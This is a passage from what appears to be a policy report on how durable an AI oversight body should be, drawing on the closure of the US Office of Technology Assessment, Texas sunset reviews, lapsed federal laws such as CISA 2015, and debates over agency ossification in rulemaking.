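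Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, conclude that the symbolism of cutting OTA mattered far more than bias or missile defence. The new Speaker of the House, Newt Gingrich, wanted to eliminate one of Congress's own agencies before demanding deeper cuts in the executive branch. OTA was the smallest and had few defenders. It had worked mainly for committee chairs, and the large class of new members hardly knew it existed.

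### Closed without a sunset or a repeal

Amo Houghton, a Republican representative, tried to save the office's work by moving it to the Congressional Research Service, with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million instead of $22 million. The Senate's appropriations committee said a merger would seriously harm the research service. The Librarian of Congress, whose institution houses the service, also opposed the plan, and the final law left it out.

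That law gave the office $3.6 million for an "orderly closure". President Clinton vetoed the first bill, but only because he thought Congress should not fund itself before the rest of the government. Congress passed the same text again, and it became law on 19 November 1995, after the office had closed on 29 September.

Congress never repealed the office's founding statute, which still provides for a board, a director with a term of up to six years, and a right to information from executive agencies. But the office needed a new appropriation every year, so its funding was about as secure as that of a body with a one-year sunset clause.

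A real sunset clause might have ended the office sooner. If its authority had come up for renewal in 1984 or 1985, during the dispute over missile defence, either the Republican Senate or President Reagan could have blocked the renewal. Having no end date probably helped the office survive that period, but it didn't protect the office once a majority in both chambers wanted to eliminate its funding.

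### What disappeared and what moved

| What the office had | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| About 200 staff and contractors | They dispersed; by one count about fifty went to the National Academies |
| Its reports | They remain available in a public archive |
| A network of outside experts | The experts were still there, but Congress no longer had this office to convene them |
| Its methods | European parliamentary offices had adapted them; GAO had to develop its own |
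| Its ties to committees | They ended |

Many of the office's former employees went to the National Academies, private nonprofits that advise the government on science. An Academies panel usually seeks a consensus and recommends a course of action, whereas OTA expected disagreement and presented a choice of options. The Academies also do most of their government work for executive agencies. When Congress orders a study, the money normally passes through one of those agencies. Blair told Congress in 2006 that this contracting often took six to nine months, and that the average study then took another 18 months.

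Congress turned to the Academies at first, requesting or mandating 59 of their reports in 1997 and 1998, compared with about 22 in a typical two-year Congress. By 2001–02 the number had returned to normal. The Congressional Research Service lists several possible reasons for the decline, including tighter budgets, reports that did not suit lawmakers' needs, and a fall in demand. If demand did fall, the office's former staff may have overestimated how much Congress missed it.

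The office's reports outlasted its working relationships with Congress. The Federation of American Scientists has maintained a public archive of them for decades, according to its *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*, and people continued to use some of the studies long after 1995. When someone sent anthrax to Congress in 2001, members looked for the office's 1993 reports on weapons of mass destruction. They could read the old analysis but could no longer ask the staff who wrote it what had changed.

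Gingrich thought members could talk to scientists themselves. Blair compares Congress to someone buying a house, who gets plenty of opinions from interested parties but still needs an independent inspector. After 1995, members still had plenty of experts to consult, but they had lost a group that could compare the experts' claims, knew which questions a bill raised, and had earned some trust from both parties.

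The harm the closure did to Congress's decisions is hard to estimate because Congress was losing expertise in other ways at the same time. Committee staff fell by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015, and GAO's workforce shrank by 39 percent between 1992 and 1998. Some of the ignorance that people attribute to the closure would have existed anyway.

### The slow replacement at GAO

In 2001 Congress told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment. GAO published the study, which covered fingerprint scanners and similar technologies for border control, in November 2002. Keiper called it impressive, but an outside review found it only minimally useful to Congress, perhaps because GAO had little experience with this kind of policy analysis.

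GAO published 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, but none between April 2005 and July 2010. At its height, OTA produced 20 to 30 reports a year, although that figure includes shorter studies. GAO published its first general assessment of artificial intelligence in March 2018, more than 22 years after OTA closed.

In 2019, at Congress's direction, GAO created a larger unit called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. GAO planned to expand it from 49 staff to 70 by the end of that fiscal year and eventually to as many as 140, depending on demand. By March 2025 the unit had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). It had also given Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024. The unit averaged about five assessments a year, compared with fewer than one a year before it was created.

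This record supports only part of the loss-of-expertise argument. Congress went without a comparable service for a very long time, but mainly because it chose to. In 2004, for example, the House rejected a proposal to spend $30 million on a technology assessment centre at GAO. Once Congress wanted a bigger unit and paid for it, output rose about fivefold within six years, much less time than Congress had taken to decide to rebuild.

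Observers disagree about whether the new unit matches the old office. Michael McCord, who served on a panel that reviewed Congress's science advice in 2019, noted that GAO is designed to review how programmes performed, while technology assessment looks ahead. Blair thinks GAO has not reproduced the peer review and the access to expert staff and outside advisers that made OTA's reports strong. Graves and Schuman are more positive: they found the unit competent and wanted it to keep most of the work, alongside a smaller new office that would scan for emerging technologies.

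A unit inside a larger agency also shares that agency's budget troubles. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, which advocates reviving OTA, warned of cuts that put 2,200 GAO jobs at risk and could have eliminated technology assessment there. Congress did not make cuts that large. GAO requested $860 million for fiscal year 2027, 5.9 percent more than it received for 2026, but that budget would support 3,210 full-time posts across the agency, 10.2 percent fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2024. GAO lists science and technology among its five priorities, which may protect the unit from the deepest cuts.

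### Thirty years of attempts to bring it back

Because the old statute is still in force, Congress could reopen the office just by funding it. Congress would then have to appoint a board, which would find a director, who would hire the rest of the staff.

Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, introduced bills to revive the office in 2001 and 2003, the first with 87 cosponsors, and later sought smaller sums through amendments to spending bills. In 2016 the House rejected a $2.5 million amendment by 223 votes to 179. The closest attempt came in 2019, when the House passed a spending bill with $6 million for the office. The final compromise with the Senate dropped that money and added $40 million to GAO's budget, part of it for science staff.

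Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) attributes that defeat largely to the panel on which McCord served. The panel had recommended strengthening the existing agencies and creating a small office of science advisers. It did not evaluate reopening OTA, partly because Congress had spent nearly two decades building up GAO for the same purpose. McCord also doubted that Congress would sustain a revived OTA, since it had declined to bring the office back for 25 years. By 2019, GAO's partial replacement of OTA and OTA's long absence had become reasons not to restore it.

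Congress can revive an agency it has closed. In 1995 it also defunded the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small body that advises agencies on their procedures, and in 2009 it restarted the conference with $1.5 million.

The latest attempt to revive OTA began in October 2026. Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) announced that four Democrats and a Republican were sponsoring a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. One aim is to help lawmakers deal with AI, according to Will's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (2026). If both chambers do not pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will die and its sponsors will have to start again.

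An earlier, similar bill, from 2019, tried to correct the weakness that had left the old office with so few supporters. It would have let any member of Congress request an assessment, and let staff give briefings and informal advice without waiting for the board. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) similarly argues that a new office will last if members find it useful enough to keep using it. That seems right, but an office open to requests from all 535 members would have to turn many of them down. The old one already received more requests from committee chairs alone than it could handle.

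### The Danish Board of Technology

Denmark's parliament set up a technology board in the mid-1980s and gave it a permanent legal basis in 1995, the year OTA closed. The board became known for consensus conferences, for which it recruited a panel of about fifteen members of the public to study a subject such as gene technology and question experts in open session. The panel chose the questions and wrote its own conclusions for parliament and the press. OTA had consulted organised interest groups but rarely asked ordinary citizens to reach a judgment.

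In late 2011 the Danish government withdrew the board's public funding. The board became a nonprofit foundation in 2012, kept its name and continued with paid projects, many of them for the European Union. In 2015 it helped organise a consultation on climate policy in which about 10,000 citizens in more than seventy countries took part on the same day. Some of OTA's former staff had also tried to continue privately, through an Institute for Technology Assessment, but it did not last long.

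The Danish board probably did better because it already had partners abroad and could compete for European research money. Unlike the American office, it kept its people and methods together. But as a foundation that lives on projects, it has to study what its clients will pay for, and it no longer has a public grant that lets it raise unwelcome subjects with its own parliament. The board had consulted citizens for 25 years, yet it was about as easy to defund as the American office, which had served committee chairs.

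### From an adviser to a regulator

An advisory office is unusually easy to close because nobody legally needs its work. When OTA shut, no company lost a licence and no product had to leave the market. Britain's fertility regulator is harder to close because clinics cannot lawfully offer certain treatments without its licence. If a government closed it, another body would have to take over its licensing, or parliament would have to change the law. An AI regulator that approved models before release would have similar protection, while one that only published test results would be easier to close, as OTA was.

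A regulator also faces stronger opposition than OTA did. OTA annoyed supporters of missile defence, but it could not fine anyone or delay a product. Companies subject to those powers have more reason to lobby for budget cuts, which can weaken a regulator without closing it. OTA's history offers little evidence about that danger, or about how often agencies in general survive, which researchers have studied across hundreds of cases.

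The loss of expertise could be either worse or milder for a body that tests AI than it was for OTA. OTA's reports stayed useful for a decade or more because subjects such as nuclear proliferation and dementia changed slowly. Test results for an AI model may be out of date within a year, so an archive would preserve much less of the body's value. A government would need to keep a team that can test the next model, and in the current job market many of its members would probably leave for AI companies. But knowledge that ages so quickly has to be renewed constantly anyway, and a well-funded government could hire people with newer skills. GAO's growth after 2019 suggests that this can take a few years once lawmakers have agreed to pay, though in OTA's case that agreement took more than two decades.

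## Sunset clauses and sunset reviews

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment during a budget fight, without a scheduled date or a formal study of whether the office was still useful. Supporters of sunset clauses want lawmakers to make such decisions on a known date and with evidence. To supply that evidence, many US states have paired the clause with a sunset review, in which officials evaluate a body before lawmakers decide whether to renew, change or end it.

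### How Texas reviews an agency

Texas has run sunset reviews since 1977. Each agency in the scheme ends on a date set by the legislature unless lawmakers pass a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) lists 134 bodies due for review over the next 12 years, or about 22 in each two-year cycle.

The commission has ten legislators and two members of the public, and its staff do most of the investigating. The cycle that ends in 2027 covers 16 bodies, from the state health department to the regulator of funeral homes.

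| Stage | What happens | Dates in this cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | The agency describes its work, results and problems in a public report | September 2025 |
| Staff report | Commission staff investigate and publish recommendations | September 2025 to January 2027 |
| Hearing and vote | The agency responds, the public testifies, and the commission votes at a second meeting | Same period, after each staff report |
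| Bill | The legislature debates a bill to continue the agency and can rewrite the commission's proposals | January to June 2027 |
| Outcome | The agency continues with changes; if no bill passes, it is abolished and has up to a year to wind down | After the session |

Comments the staff receive before publishing their report stay confidential, so a business can criticise its regulator without the regulator finding out. State law requires the staff to consider whether the agency has met its goals, whether it duplicates another agency's work, whether lighter rules would protect the public equally well, and whether closing it would cost the state federal money. They must also consider how the agency oversees any AI systems it uses.

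The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. Lawmakers abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright. They abolished another 54 but merged them or transferred their work elsewhere. That leaves about 507 reviews, or 84 percent, after which the body carried on, usually with changes. (Some agencies have been through several reviews, so these are not 603 separate bodies.)

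In 2025 Texas abolished its Lottery Commission in this way. The review found that the agency had been passive in critical functions and had no clear vision for its future. Lawmakers passed neither of the two bills that would have continued the agency, and it ceased to exist on 1 September. The lottery continued because another law moved it to the state's licensing department and gave it a new abolition date in 2029.

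The commission estimates that its reviews have produced $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar of its own budget. The ratio leaves out the time that agencies spend preparing for review. The latest round is expected to save a net $135 million over five years, but all of the savings come from the prison department, mainly from moving inmates through rehabilitation programmes faster. The recommendations for two other agencies will cost money.

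### The spread and retreat of state sunset laws

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976. Common Cause, a citizens' lobby that wanted agencies to answer more directly to elected lawmakers, helped lead the campaign. Eventually 36 states adopted broad sunset laws, but by 1992 only 22 still used the process. Some of the others had repealed their laws or replaced them with performance audits that carried no threat of abolition.

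Gersen attributes the loss of interest to the burden of the reviews. Agencies had to prepare for them, legislative committees had to conduct them, and the benefits seemed small or uncertain. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi wrote in 1982 that states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway. A more favourable study of Tennessee from the same period found that legislators there were reviewing agencies more than before.

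The most ambitious study of the economic effect, by Jones and Quandt, uses about 60 years of state data. On average, they associate adopting a sunset law with real output per person about 27 percent higher within ten years, or roughly $9,000. That is too large to take at face value. Texas claims savings of $1.1 billion over four decades, and its economy produces more than $2 trillion a year. Lighter regulation could add much more than the budget savings, but it is very unlikely to add a quarter of a state's income. Texas also had an oil boom in the years after it adopted its law, and such differences are hard to control for when comparing states. Jones and Quandt report that the average effect shrinks when they drop poorly matched states, and that some groups of states show losses.

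Their finding that the gains tapered off after about five years is easier to believe. They suggest that the first reviews cleared a backlog of low-value agencies, and that the surviving agencies then learned how to pass and the process became routine. If so, a state gets most of the benefit from its first round of reviews, and reviews of a newly created AI body would have no such backlog to clear.

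### The argument for an end date

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson proposed that every constitution and every law should expire after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation." Modern supporters of sunset clauses focus more on what lawmakers can learn. They argue that a deadline produces evidence about whether a body works, that lawmakers will use this evidence, and that the body's staff will perform better if they believe it could end.

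Gersen makes the fullest case that temporary laws help lawmakers learn. When lawmakers first respond to a new risk, they know little about it and may be reacting to a frightening event. A temporary law lets them act at once and decide again when they know more and the public is calmer. Lobbyists often know more about an industry than lawmakers do, but a lobbyist who will need a renewal in three years has a reason not to mislead lawmakers now. Gersen compares temporary laws to venture capital, where investors release money in stages and can abandon a disappointing project.

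A made-up example shows when a second decision is worth having. Suppose a law has a 60 percent chance of bringing a benefit of 10 a year and a 40 percent chance of doing harm of 10 a year, depending on whether its authors judged the risk correctly. If the law is permanent and nobody repeals it, it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 a year on average. Now suppose the law expires after three years, by which time everyone knows whether it was a mistake. Lawmakers always let a bad law expire, and they renew a good one with probability g. From the fourth year, the law is worth 6g a year on average, so the sunset clause is better if lawmakers renew a good law more than a third of the time.

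But if the authors were 90 percent likely to be right, the permanent law would be worth 8 a year and the temporary one 9g. Lawmakers would have to renew a good law at least eight times in nine for the temporary law to do as well as the permanent one. The example favours expiry, since it assumes that lawmakers always find out whether a law is good and that nobody repeals a bad permanent law. Even so, it suggests that an end date suits an uncertain rule better than a task lawmakers are fairly sure they will still need.

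Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, argues in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* that AI laws should have end dates so that outdated rules do not stay in force out of habit. His example is the rule that lorry drivers must put warning triangles on the road behind a stopped lorry. A driverless lorry has nobody to do this, and regulators had not approved warning lights as a substitute. But his example concerns a rule, and an agency with enough staff and legal power could update such a rule without facing abolition itself.

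### Producing evidence by the deadline

The Texas reviews produce evidence because the state pays a permanent staff to collect it and requires agencies to cooperate. A sunset clause without a review sets an expiry date but provides no such evidence. Frazier accepts that evaluations can leave out critical information and that poorly drafted clauses often lack clear criteria. He proposes that lawmakers write the criteria in advance and ask the growing number of university AI law centres to act as independent evaluators. Academics could probably assess a law's published effects quite well, but without a legal right to the records of a testing body or the companies it tests, they would miss much of the evidence they needed.

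Reviews of short-lived bodies are also hard to time. The current Texas cycle takes about 21 months from the first self-evaluations to the end of the legislative session. Under a three-year sunset, such as the one lawmakers have proposed for CAISI, a review on that timetable would have to begin about 15 months after the law took effect. A new office might still be hiring then, as many temporary commissions are after a year or more, and the reviewers would have few results to judge.

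One possible remedy is what Frazier calls a sunrise clause, which lets a law take effect only after the regulator has shown that it can enforce it. He mentions California's privacy agency, which fell behind on its deadlines for writing rules. A court then delayed enforcement of those rules. Lawmakers could similarly start a sunset clock only once an office has hired a certain number of engineers. They would also need a backstop date, or a government that disliked the office could leave it unstaffed indefinitely.

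The end date can also distort the evidence about whether a law works. Gersen points out that companies may delay costly changes if they expect a law to disappear. The law then appears not to work, and lawmakers may drop it even though it would have worked if companies had thought it was permanent. Companies also rush to use a temporary benefit before it ends, which makes it look more effective than it is. He concludes that temporary laws are better for learning when the useful information comes from sources such as scientific research and does not depend on how the regulated companies behave.

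Research on how to test AI models will advance whether or not a particular office has an end date, but a short sunset on a licensing law could give companies a reason to delay building better safeguards.

### What lawmakers do with the evidence

Since 2001 the Texas legislature has adopted 80 percent of the sunset commission's recommended changes to the law. This is a high rate for an advisory body, partly because ten of the commission's twelve members are legislators, who know what their colleagues will accept. Many of the changes are substantial. When the commission reviewed the state's alcohol regulator in 2018 and 2019, it found that the industry was still operating under laws from 1935. The resulting bill cut licence and permit types from 75 to 36.

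Congress is less consistent. Gersen describes a temporary tax credit for employers who hired disadvantaged workers, which Congress extended despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. In other cases, lawmakers let a tax break expire or thoroughly rewrote a programme at renewal, as they did in 1986 with the programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites. Gersen concludes that Congress neither renews everything automatically nor simply follows the evidence, and that nobody had made a comprehensive count.

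Surveillance law offers some support for the idea that deadlines make Congress deliberate. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) examines the repeated renewals of Section 702, which lets US intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. The 2024 deadline forced a serious debate in the House over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search this material for Americans' messages, and the proposal failed on a tied vote of 212 to 212. Congress then renewed the power for two years with new limits on FBI searches, but it also widened the range of companies that must cooperate.

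### Whether anyone believes the threat

Jones and Quandt think sunset laws work only when lawmakers have to vote for renewal and might plausibly refuse. The 16 percent rate of abolition or merger in Texas gives agencies there some reason to take the process seriously, and the abolition of the Lottery Commission probably reminded them of the risk.

Expiry dates in the federal budget often have no consequence, because Congress routinely funds programmes whose authorizations of appropriations have expired. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* lists 1,264 expired authorizations. About half had run out at least ten years before, and the oldest dated from 1980. Congress provided $516 billion that year for activities with expired authorizations, and nearly two-thirds went to activities whose authorizations had ended more than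 a decade earlier.

The money is concentrated in a few large programmes, with 24 laws accounting for $470 billion of the total. The office could not match 773 of the expired authorizations to any funding. Some of the programmes they covered may have closed, but others may receive money from a larger account that does not name them.

The Congressional Budget Office found another 308 authorizations that were due to expire during 2026. Lawmakers can usually miss such a deadline without disrupting anything, so it puts little pressure on the responsible committees to write a new authorization on time.

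A clause that terminates an office or its powers is a more credible threat. But the more serious the consequences of expiry, the more an opponent can gain by blocking renewal.

### Bargaining at the deadline

James Madison objected in his reply to Jefferson that lobbying and factional conflict would grow as each law neared its end, and that a country would lose the benefits of stability. Gersen is generally sympathetic to temporary laws, but thinks legislatures probably choose them more for political reasons than to get better information.

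In *Lasting Legislation* (2011), tax law scholar Rebecca Kysar argues that sunset clauses harm the political process and lack most of the benefits their supporters expect. One supposed benefit is honesty about costs. Congress estimates the cost of a bill over a limited number of years, so a permanent tax break can look cheaper than it is. If the tax break is temporary, lawmakers must count its cost again at every renewal. Kysar replies that they can avoid this discipline by changing the baseline against which they measure cost or by exempting the renewal from budget rules.

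Kysar has also argued that expiring tax breaks let politicians repeatedly collect support from the same industries. The federal tax credit for company research began as a temporary measure in 1981, and Congress extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Companies that relied on it had to lobby for each extension. With an expiring regulator, companies could instead demand concessions in return for their support. For example, a company might support the renewal of an AI testing office only if lawmakers removed the office's power to delay a release.

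Fagan and Faure (2011) reply in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars* that Kysar's argument is persuasive for taxes but that she applies it too widely. They think the right choice depends on the field. Their reply has some merit, because a tax break has an organised group of beneficiaries who will pay to keep it, while the benefits of a safety regulator are spread across the public. But this may make a regulator more vulnerable, because the companies it regulates are often better organised than the people it protects.

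Texas has seen bargaining of both kinds. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that sunset bills have become "must pass" legislation, to which interest groups attach measures that expand government. In 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held back a bill that would have extended five agencies, including the board that licenses doctors. His reasons had little to do with how well the board did its job. He wanted the governor to call a special session on other matters, including a bill about which public bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor called the session, lawmakers quickly extended the agencies, and the bathroom bill failed.

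Some scholars see the leverage as an advantage. *Sunset Legislation in the States*, a study from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, treats the review as a way for legislators to influence agencies that would otherwise listen mainly to the governor and special interests. This influence could help where an agency has drifted from its mission. It could also discourage staff at an office that tests AI models from publishing an unwelcome result in the year before a renewal vote.

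### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The Civil Aeronautics Board is the best American example of a major regulator that closed on schedule. From 1938 it decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. By the mid-1970s economists had strong evidence that these controls kept fares high. Flights within California and within Texas, which the board did not control, cost much less than interstate flights of similar length. The economist Alfred Kahn became the board's chairman in 1977 and began relaxing its rules.

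In October 1978 Congress passed a law that dismantled the system in stages. The board lost its control over domestic routes at the end of 1981 and over domestic fares a year later, and it closed at the end of 1984. Shortly before it closed, Congress moved the board's remaining work, such as international routes and consumer protection, to the Department of Transportation. Airlines had several years to adjust, and every essential duty still had an agency to perform it.

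But Congress had already decided that the board's main job was unnecessary and used the end date to carry out that decision, so this was hardly a test of sunset review. The evidence for the decision came from cheaper flights within two large states and did not depend on a deadline.

The same law also created Essential Air Service, a ten-year subsidy programme to protect small towns that might lose their air service. Congress extended the programme for another ten years in 1987 and removed the end date in 1996. Local beneficiaries fought for the subsidy, whereas few people wanted to save the board by 1984.

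### The chemical-security lapse

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme expired in July 2023 although almost everyone in Congress supported it. It covered around 3,200 sites that held chemicals terrorists might steal or set off. The sites had to follow approved security plans, and federal officials inspected the sites and checked the names of people with access against a terrorist watch list. Congress had authorized the programme in 2006 for three years and then extended it repeatedly.

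That month the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for another two years. Senate supporters asked for unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can stop, and Senator Rand Paul objected. He wanted Congress to examine whether the programme worked before renewing it. The authority lapsed on 28 July, so the government could no longer enforce the standards, inspect the sites or check names. Two years later Congress had still not restored it.

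Paul's demand for evidence was reasonable, and sunset clauses are supposed to prompt such demands. But the lapse stopped the inspections, which had been one of the main sources of information about security at the sites, and didn't lead Congress to conduct the missing evaluation. The main chemical industry association had asked for renewal, so the failure cannot be blamed on companies escaping a regulator. The Senate could have held a full debate and vote, but that would have taken several days, and its leaders had other priorities.

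### The cyber information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress set to expire after ten years, shows a milder form of the same problem. It lets companies share information about cyber threats with the government and with one another, and protects them from certain lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they do. The act creates no agency, but companies depend on its legal protections much as they might depend on an AI office's power to receive confidential test results.

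| End date | How Congress set it |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The original act |
| 30 January 2026 | A funding law of 12 November 2025, after a lapse of six weeks |
| 30 September 2026 | A funding law of 3 February 2026, after a lapse of a few days |
| 11 December 2026 | A stopgap funding law |

The first renewal came in the law that reopened the government after the 2025 shutdown (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). The second applied retroactively from the original expiry date (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). This helped companies that had kept sharing information during the gap, but they had done so without knowing that Congress would remove the legal risk. A funding measure set the current expiry date (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing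 law*, 2026), so in early December 2026 the law was days away from expiring again.

Lawmakers from both parties want a long renewal. In 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously to extend the law until 2035, with some changes, but the full House has not voted on that bill. Paul is again the obstacle in the Senate, where he now chairs the committee responsible. He told Roll Call that he would support a long renewal if it included his amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Business groups have asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026).

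The repeated deadlines have not made Congress examine the law more closely. In February 2026 it changed only the law's expiration date, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that the law would benefit from an update for AI, such as a definition of distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. He asked for a medium-length renewal of the existing text to give lawmakers time to write the new definitions.

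Another common objection to sunset clauses is that they create uncertainty for companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warns that short renewals and lapses make it hard for companies to plan. Cybersecurity Dive noted that firms that had stopped sharing might not start again for an extension of about two months. The damage so far seems modest, though. Daniel had not seen "too much change" among companies already sharing, and thought the main effect was probably to discourage new ones from joining. He also reported fewer government threat alerts, but attributed the drop to staff and budget cuts.

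Frazier proposes addressing the uncertainty with clearer criteria for renewal. These would help companies guess what a fair-minded legislature would do, but unclear criteria did not cause either federal lapse. In both cases a large majority favoured renewal, but one senator could delay it because the Senate's leaders did not allow enough time for a full vote.

A procedural change might help more. In 1979 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a federal sunset scheme in which the president and Congress would review related agencies together, year by year. If the responsible committees did not act on the president's recommendations within a year, the recommendations would go automatically to a protected vote in each chamber. Congress never passed a general sunset law of this kind. An AI statute could include the same guaranteed vote, along with a wind-down year like the one in Texas so that testing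 continued while lawmakers dealt with a missed deadline. A majority could still end the office, but a single committee chair would find it much harder to end it by delaying.

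## Permanent agencies and the problem of ossification

Lawmakers can avoid renewal fights by leaving the end date out of the founding law. Most major US regulators, including the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), have no end date. Critics say that such agencies ossify, meaning that their rules, procedures or missions become too rigid to adapt to changed facts. People use the word for three separate complaints: agencies make rules too slowly, they lose the will to regulate as they age, and the industries they regulate come to control them.

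### What an agency gains from having no end date

Much of what a regulator's staff need to know is of little use elsewhere. In *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty concluded from a model that officials will make the effort to learn it if they expect to keep their jobs and have some influence over policy.

An end date weakens both expectations. Suppose a new engineer at an AI testing office needs nine months to learn its tools and its way of judging results. If the office closes after three years, those months take up a quarter of the longest career anyone can have there, compared with about 6 percent of a twelve-year career. The model also implies that the people most willing to stay are those with strong views about policy, so lawmakers who want experts may have to accept some officials with an agenda. Even a permanent office may lose engineers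 who could earn several times as much at an AI company.

A lasting agency can also compare cases over time. An office that had tested five generations of models by the same method could say whether a dangerous ability was growing, and its staff could explain that an odd result three years earlier came from a fault in the test. After Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, no staff remained to update its reports.

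Finally, companies cannot wait for a permanent regulator to disappear. In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell asked the Food and Drug Administration for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law of the time, the company could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed the application, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60-day period. The company complained to her superiors, but the agency's power had no expiry date. In November 1961 doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application the following March. Kelsey had joined the agency only a month before the application arrived, so the case is better evidence for giving agencies lasting powers than for keeping their staff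 in long careers.

### Slow rulemaking

US agencies make most of their binding rules through notice and comment, in which they publish a proposal, invite the public to respond, and then publish a final rule with their reasons. *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (McGarity, 1992) argued that this once simple procedure had become rigid and burdensome.

McGarity mainly blamed the courts. In the early 1970s federal judges developed the "hard look" doctrine, which required an agency to explain a rule in detail, justify any departure from its earlier decisions and consider alternatives. A court could cancel a rule that did not meet these requirements. Agencies responded by assembling enormous records to defend each rule, while Congress and the White House added further requirements, such as cost-benefit analysis. McGarity expected agencies to issue fewer rules, take longer over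 them, abandon more proposals and turn to less suitable tools.

Car safety regulation seemed to support his view. The federal road safety agency lost six of twelve court cases over its rules but only one over a recall. It came to rely almost entirely on recalls, which deal with a defect after the cars are on the road.

Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked whether such cases were typical. They collected all 2,792 notice-and-comment proposals that the Department of the Interior issued from 1950 to 1990 and matched them to final rules. They chose this department because its main agencies existed throughout the period and regulated many subjects, from grazing and mining to endangered species. They compared the years before 1976 with the supposedly ossified years that followed.

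| Measure | Before 1976 | 1976 to 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Final rules issued within 200 days of the proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Final rules issued within a year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

The department's yearly output of rules rose by more than half between the two periods. Output seems to have followed demand from Congress. It grew fastest at the Fish and Wildlife Service, which had to carry out the Endangered Species Act of 1973, and fell at the Bureau of Indian Affairs, which was getting less attention from Congress by the 1980s. The agencies also did not publish more rules without inviting comments, as they might have done if they were avoiding the procedure.

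Rules did take longer, but Yackee and Yackee doubt that they took too long. Only seventeen took five years or more. They add that the extra time may have improved the rules. A typical final rule from 1959 said that the agency had considered "all relevant matters presented" without specifying them. By 1986 the Park Service was writing nearly 6,000 words to answer comments on a rule about structures and signs in one Washington park.

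The administrative lawyer Richard Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the test had missed the problem. He accepts that agencies can issue routine rules quickly, but argues that ossification affects only the hundred or so rules a year with large economic stakes. Most of the delay, he says, comes before an agency publishes its proposal, a stage that Yackee and Yackee did not measure. He cites a study of ninety EPA rules by Wendy Wagner and two colleagues, in which the agency took an average of four years to prepare a proposal and another year and a half to finish the rule. Workplace safety rules took even longer, averaging more than seven years between 1981 and 2010, according to a Government Accountability Office finding cited in Safety+Health's *Unmaking a rule*.

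Pierce relies too heavily on the EPA figures when he suggests that most of Interior's rules really took six to eight years, because rules on toxic air pollution are a poor guide to how long it takes to prepare a rule on fishing in a wildlife refuge. He also notes that agencies rarely meet the deadlines Congress sets for rules, although some of those deadlines may have been unrealistic. His main objection, that an average over thousands of minor rules reveals little about a few important ones, still stands, and Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that agencies may have avoided proposing controversial rules.

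It is less clear that courts and the White House cause the delays. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) examined all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that extra procedures did not generally slow rules down and might have sped them up. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a study of 150 EPA rules that found barely any link between White House review and the time a rule took. Important rules might be slow because their subjects are difficult and the companies affected fight them.

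Rules for frontier AI models would probably belong to the slow group, since the stakes are high and the companies have money for lawsuits. But a sunset date for the agency would not speed up its rulemaking. If an AI regulator needed five and a half years for a major rule, as the EPA did in Wagner's sample, a three-year sunset would close it before it had issued one. Slow procedures also hinder governments that want fewer rules. OMB's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, a memo from the White House budget office, names ossification as an obstacle to the administration's agenda and speeds up the review of deregulation.

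### Ageing into passivity

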